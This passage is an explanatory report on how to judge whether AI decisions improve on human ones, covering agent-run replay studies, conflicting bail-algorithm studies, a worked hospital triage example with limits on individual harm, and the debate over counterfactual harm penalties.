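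On average, each of the 13 models tested raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points, though the differences between models could have been due to chance. In one run, the agent's main mistake was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Several models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five reruns, compared with one in five when it repeated its original action. Some changes did harm. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, which reduced the successes from three in five to none.

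The models that reviewed runs afterwards could use the fact that the run had failed. The researchers also had five models supervise runs step by step, before the outcome was known. Each supervising model could replace one action, just before the agent did something irreversible. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45 points when it reviewed them afterwards but by only 31 points when it supervised them. People who review a failed run also have hindsight, so asking them what they would have done could make the human baseline too good.

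ReplayRCA does not provide a human baseline, because AI models chose all the replacement actions. Resetting the shop shows what would happen after a refund of €50 instead of €30, but not which amount an employee would have chosen. To find out, an evaluator would have to pause the run, show an employee the information available at that point, and record the employee's choice before revealing the agent's. The evaluator could then run both choices and observe both potential outcomes.

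Even this would measure only the effect of one human decision, because the agent then takes over again. To find out how an employee would have handled the whole task, we have to let the employee finish it. Each repetition then needs a different employee, because anyone who has done the task will remember it.

The evaluator would also need a random sample of runs. The 62 runs were all failures, chosen because they were hard for the agent to recover from, so the average effect on them doesn't show how often human decisions would improve ordinary work. Outside a simulation, the evaluator also can't undo an email sent to a real customer. An evaluator could simulate the customer's reply, but the simulated buyers in Chen's study did not correctly predict which people would resist.

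### Why the bail studies disagree

The bail studies seem to contradict one another. The algorithm did better than judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, but worse than the judge in Dane County. Utah used the same risk scores as Dane County, with local rules for turning them into recommendations. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, while the Dane County judge was more lenient than it.

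| Court | Judges release | Algorithm releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 73.6% | Same share, by design | Favours the algorithm |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 83% | Same share as each judge, by design | Favours the algorithm over 90% of judges |
| Dane County | 74.8% | 63.5% | Favours the judge on unnecessary bail |
| Utah | 18.3% | 66.0% | Depends on the cost of each mistake |

*In Dane County and Utah, "release" means release without cash bail, and the figures are for cases in which judges did not see the tool's advice. Some people who have to pay bail do so and go home.*

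The reversal between Dane County and Utah comes mostly from the judges. The tool recommended release about equally often in both places, while the judges' release rates differed by more than 56 percentage points. This comparison doesn't depend on assumptions about missing outcomes, but the two places also had different defendants and procedures.

In Dane County, the tool would impose more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, but this doesn't prove that it is worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones, because it is also stricter. Per thousand defendants, the tool would require cash bail from 365 and the judge from 252. About a quarter of the defendants in the trial were later arrested for a new offence. If 250 of the thousand would commit one when released, even a perfect ranking of defendants by risk would lead to at least 115 unnecessary bail decisions at the tool's level of strictness,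 compared with at least two at the judge's.

The New York and mid-Atlantic studies avoid this problem by comparing the algorithm and judges at equal release rates. This also removes most of the disagreement over how to weigh the two kinds of error, releasing people who would misbehave and jailing people who would not. If two systems jail the same number of people and one jails ten more who would have misbehaved, it must also jail ten fewer who would not have. That system makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better however we weigh them. In Dane County and Utah, the weights matter because the tool and the judges differ in strictness.

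An evaluator could separate strictness from skill in Dane County by changing the tool's cut-off until it required bail as often as the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate any rule that uses the recorded facts, so their trial data would allow this, but the resulting range might be too wide to show whether the tool or the judge was better. The original comparison is still the right one for a court that plans to adopt the tool with its existing cut-off.

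The choice of outcome does not explain the difference between the New York and Dane County results. New York's main result concerns missed court dates, which Ben-Michael and colleagues also measured in Dane County. There, the judge did better than the tool if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, and the result was inconclusive below that ratio. For new violent offences, the judge did better even if an unnecessary bail decision was only 0.35 times as bad as an offence.

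Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the results may partly reflect the quality of the tool used. This is plausible, but even the mid-Atlantic city's basic points system beat most judges, and machine learning improved on it only slightly. To measure how much the algorithm matters, researchers would need to run New York's algorithm on Dane County's cases, or Dane County's tool on New York's.

The studies' different assumptions about missing outcomes are unlikely to explain their opposite verdicts. The results in New York, the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County held up in tests that relied little or not at all on such assumptions. The scores from Utah are less secure because Imai and colleagues had to assume unconfoundedness.

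Dane County's result may also reflect an unusually good judge. The trial compared the tool with one judge, and about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than their algorithm. The Dane County judge also made decisions at a hearing, while those in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided beforehand from a written report. The judge may therefore have had more useful private information, more skill, or both. The existing studies can't separate these explanations. A court could do so by having several judges each decide a randomly chosen set of cases from the file alone and the rest after a hearing.

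## Judging whether AI overrides help or harm

A baseline that passes these tests can still support several verdicts. An evaluator might conclude that AI overrides improve outcomes on average, that they improve outcomes for every group, or that a particular override harmed a particular person.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Overrides improve outcomes on average | The rate of bad outcomes under the AI's decisions and under people's, across the disagreement set |
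| Overrides improve outcomes for every group | The same two rates within each group, with enough cases in each |
| An override harmed a particular person | What a human would have decided in that case, and what would then have happened to that person |

Suppose a hospital tests an AI that decides which patients go home and which stay overnight. Doctors and the AI each decide on the same 20,000 patients, and they disagree about 2,000. A coin toss settles each disagreement, so 1,000 patients get the AI's decision and 1,000 get the doctor's. Serious complications follow 100 of the AI's decisions (10%) and 150 of the doctors' (15%).

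The AI's overrides therefore prevent about five complications per 100 disagreements, with a range of two to eight that accounts only for chance. Since doctors and the AI disagree on one patient in ten, the overrides prevent about 0.5 complications per 100 patients overall.

### When the average hides a harmful kind of override

The hospital can also separate the disagreements by what the AI wanted to do.

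| Disagreement | Complications under the doctors | Complications under the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the patient, doctor would send them home | 28% | 4% |
| AI sends the patient home, doctor would keep them | 2% | 16% |
| Both kinds, in equal numbers | 15% | 10% |

The AI is good at spotting patients who should stay but bad at choosing who can leave. If the hospital accepted only the AI's decisions to keep patients, the complication rate among disagreements would fall to 3%. Compared with accepting all the AI's decisions, this would prevent 70 complications per 1,000 disagreements but would require 500 extra overnight stays, or about seven for each complication prevented.

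Groups of patients, such as older people or those who live alone, need the same check. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 disagreements on each side in each group, so a small group with no significant difference may still be doing worse. Testing many groups can also produce false positives. If the AI made no difference to any of 20 groups, chance would still produce a significant result in one of them on average, so the evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the outcomes.

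### How many people the overrides harm

An override harms a patient who has a complication under the AI's decision but would have had none under the doctor's. Nobody can count these patients directly. Let s be the percentage of patients who would have a complication either way. Given s, the trial's two complication rates determine the percentages of patients who are harmed, who are helped, and who would have no complication either way.

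| | No complication under the doctor | Complication under the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **No complication under the AI** | 75 + s | 15 − s (helped) |
| **Complication under the AI** | 10 − s (harmed) | s |

No percentage can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 10. If s is 10, the overrides harm nobody and help 5% of patients. If s is 0, they harm 10% and help 15%. The net gain is five points in both cases. In general,

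smallest share harmed = AI's bad-outcome rate − people's bad-outcome rate, or zero if that is negative;

largest share harmed = AI's bad-outcome rate or people's good-outcome rate, whichever is smaller.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these are the tightest limits such data allow. A larger trial would measure the 10% and the 15% more precisely, but it would not reveal s, because nobody sees the results of both decisions for the same patient. The data determine s exactly only if, for every kind of case, at least one decision has a certain outcome. Bail nearly meets this condition for missed court dates. If the AI releases someone whom a judge would have jailed, and that person misses court, the override caused the missed date.

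Recorded facts can narrow the limits. Among patients whom only the AI would send home, it harms between 14% (16 − 2) and 16%. Among those whom only the AI would keep, it harms between 0% and 4%. Averaging the two ranges gives 7% to 10%, so the overrides harm at least 7% of the patients they affect, even though they reduce complications overall.

Kallus found a real case of this in data from a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. But once Kallus took people's recorded characteristics into account, the lower limit on the share harmed by the switch was above zero, so some people who would have found work in that time with private counselling must have failed to find it with public counselling.

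The limits also affect what the hospital can tell an individual patient. After an AI override, 100 patients had complications. Based on the overall rates alone, the override may have caused the complications in anywhere from none to all of them. Among the 80 whom the AI had sent home, it caused the complications in at least 70. The hospital could tell one of those 80 that the override was probably to blame, but it could not be certain.

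### Whether individual harm should count separately

If only the number of complications matters, the hospital doesn't need to know how many patients the overrides harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that the number harmed often should matter. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a riskier drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. The gentle drug kills nobody, but 10% of all patients would die from the riskier drug when they would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the gentle drug, and that an AI judged on survival rates alone could not tell the two apart.

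Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm:

score = outcome − λ × harm.

Harm is how much better off the person would have been under some default action, and λ is the extra weight given to harm. When an AI replaces people, the natural default is what those people would have done, so measuring harm requires a human baseline.

In the hospital, the overrides harm between 7% and 10% of patients and help five percentage points more than they harm. If harming a patient counts less than 1.5 times as much as helping one, the AI does better than the doctors wherever the true figure lies in that range. If it counts more than about 1.7 times as much, the doctors do better. Between those weights, the answer depends on the true figure, which the trial can't determine.

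Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Recoveries are highest when each kind of patient gets the option with the best chance of recovery, so a rule that sometimes chooses differently must produce fewer. If the hospital counted harm double and kept the doctors in charge, it would accept 50 more complications per 1,000 disagreements.

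Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that weighting harm more heavily than benefit can lead to strange choices. Suppose you must play with a gun that kills you with probability 1/6 or switch to one that kills you with probability 1/7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching has a 6/42 chance of saving your life and a 5/42 chance of killing you when you would have lived. Someone who gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved would therefore keep the deadlier gun.

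They think the penalty makes more sense if the harm depends on who the patient is. Their example is two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails in people with a different genetic condition. Switching antidotes then sacrifices particular people to save others. By that reasoning, the hospital has more cause to worry if the AI's mistakes fall on patients with a certain illness than if complications occur at random.

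Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to bail decisions. If 1/6 of defendants are rearrested after release and 1/7 after the judge imposes cash bail, a judge could still reasonably prefer release, because bail burdens people who would not have been rearrested if released. This is a good reason to count the burden of bail. But as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary score that subtracts a fixed penalty for each use of bail can also favour release, so the example doesn't show that a court needs to know who was harmed.

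A penalty for harm can also produce a circular ranking. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare three ways of managing tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranging from death to a complete cure. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm when compared with no treatment, and the same is true of weak antibiotics when compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that compared its doctors and two AI systems in pairs could also get a circular ranking. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences that penalize harm are consistent if they cover a case's full set of potential outcomes, instead of only the outcome that occurs.

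### What a trial can measure

For yes-or-no decisions, the dispute has less practical effect than it seems. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) work out which scores an evaluator can use to compare systems with data from a randomised trial. A score may depend on outcomes that never happened, but it must be a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. The penalty for harm does not meet this condition because it depends on two potential outcomes at once, a complication under the AI and none under the doctor.

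Koch and Imai also prove that, with only two options, any score that passes the test ranks systems the same way as some ordinary score based on what actually happened. The bail example at the start illustrates this. Counting unnecessary detentions depends on how jailed people would have behaved if released. When 20 of the 90 people whom only the AI would release would have missed court, the AI made 65 errors and the judges 85. A score that ignores what jailed people would have done could instead count two points for each missed date and one for each detention. The AI then scores 2 × 20 + 60 = 100 and the judges score 2 × 15 + 90 = 120, which is again a difference of 20.

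So for a yes-or-no decision, a concern for individuals either means weighting ordinary outcomes differently or depends on an overlap that no trial can measure. An evaluator should therefore rank the AI and people by average results, state the weights used, and report the limits on individual harm beside that ranking.

With three or more options, the choice of score can matter even when a trial can measure the score. For example, a judge might choose between release, supervision and jail. Someone might regret a jail term more if supervision would have been enough. Koch and Imai show that no ordinary score can always reproduce the ranking that results from counting this extra regret.

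### Why the known harms give a biased count

Mistakes an AI causes are often easier to discover than mistakes it prevents. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with invented figures for clinicians who use AI to read cancer scans. For every 1,000 patients, the AI leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would have missed without it and to miss 10 they would have found. A missed cancer usually prompts a review, while a correct diagnosis rarely does. If reviews uncover 80% of the AI's harmful cases and 1% of its helpful ones, the hospital will learn about eight patients the AI harmed and probably none it helped.

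Lehner and Yeo then add the cost of blame. In their example, better diagnoses more than double the value of the service, but the hospital ends up 16% worse off than without AI because each miss it can trace to the AI is so costly. The problem grows as the AI and clinicians disagree more often, even if the accuracy of each stays the same, because more disagreement means more cases of both harm and benefit. In one of their simulations, the hospital avoided nearly all of this cost by never letting the AI rule out cancer on its own, and patients still benefited.

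Lehner and Yeo discuss a real accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew Cruise's licence, although a study published shortly before had found that its taxis crashed less often than human-driven ones. Lehner and Yeo argue that a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian. If so, the AI harmed that person, even if Cruise's taxis were safer on average. A regulator may have good reason to act on one such case if the fault behind it could happen again.

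Hindsight adds to the bias, because reviewers who know that a patient had cancer may be too confident that they would have seen it.

### When people were pursuing another goal

Even an accurate count of bad outcomes can mislead if people had goals other than preventing those outcomes. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia. In the early 2000s, these judges began receiving risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state recommended an alternative to jail or prison for defendants with low scores, but judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

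Their departures tended to favour young defendants, women and unemployed people. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were 6–7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older ones. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges were being lenient to young people on purpose, because courts have long treated them as less to blame for their crimes. An evaluator who looked only at reoffending would call this leniency a mistake, because young people reoffend more often. The researchers also built a second risk score to see whether judges had spotted risks that the official score missed, and found no sign of it.

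If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points more for young defendants than for older ones. It actually rose by 4 points more. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Whether judges helped by overriding the recommendations depends on how much weight youth should have in sentencing.

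Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research, including the New York bail study, may have mistaken such goals for errors. That is possible, but the objection is stronger for sentencing, where judges may properly consider blame, than for bail in places where the law limits them to considering risk. Leniency towards the young also can't explain why most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm within each age group.

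An evaluator can also calculate how much the omitted goal would have to be worth for the overrides to do more harm than good. Suppose an AI would imprison 100 young defendants whom judges would spare, and this would prevent 30 of them from committing a new crime. The overrides are harmful on balance if sparing one young person prison is worth more than preventing 0.3 of a crime. An evaluator can get the 0.3 from data, but legislators or the court have to decide whether sparing a young person is worth that much. As *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues, even choosing which outcome to predict is a value judgement.

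Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues point out that most research on whether people rely on AI too much or too little assumes someone can later check who was right, which is not possible for much of college admissions. An evaluator can report how often the AI and admissions officers disagree, and about which applicants, but can't call either side's choices errors without first choosing a goal.

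### A form for reporting the verdict

The claim that an AI "beats doctors" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A report on the hospital's trial could give the following details.

| Item | Entry for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Human compared | The hospital's duty doctors, working at normal speed without AI |
| Disagreement rate | 2,000 of 20,000 patients (10%) |
| Estimate and range | 5 fewer complications per 100 disagreements (2 to 8); overrides harm 7–10% of the patients they affect, before allowing for chance |
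| Cost ratio | AI and doctors keep equal numbers overnight, so none is needed to compare them; accepting only the AI's decisions to keep patients is better if a complication is more than 7 times as bad as an extra night |
| Flip value | The AI loses its advantage if harming a patient counts 1.5–1.7 times as much as helping one |
| Groups | 24 fewer complications per 100 when only the AI would keep the patient (20 to 28); 14 more when only the AI would send the patient home (11 to 17) |
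| Date of the baseline | Doctors' decisions from January to June 2026, compared with the version of the AI in use then |

If the estimate comes from old records instead of a trial, the range must also cover the missing outcomes, and the report should add a flip value for people's private information. The report should list the cost ratio separately because the verdict can depend on it, as it did in Dane County. It should also name any important goal the outcome leaves out, such as leniency towards the young.

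The date matters because the doctors and the AI may both change. If the hospital replaced the AI in 2027, it would have to work out again where the doctors and the AI disagree.

The hospital could use these entries to write a more useful verdict than the average: in the first half of 2026, the AI's decisions to keep patients overnight prevented complications, and its decisions to send patients home caused them.
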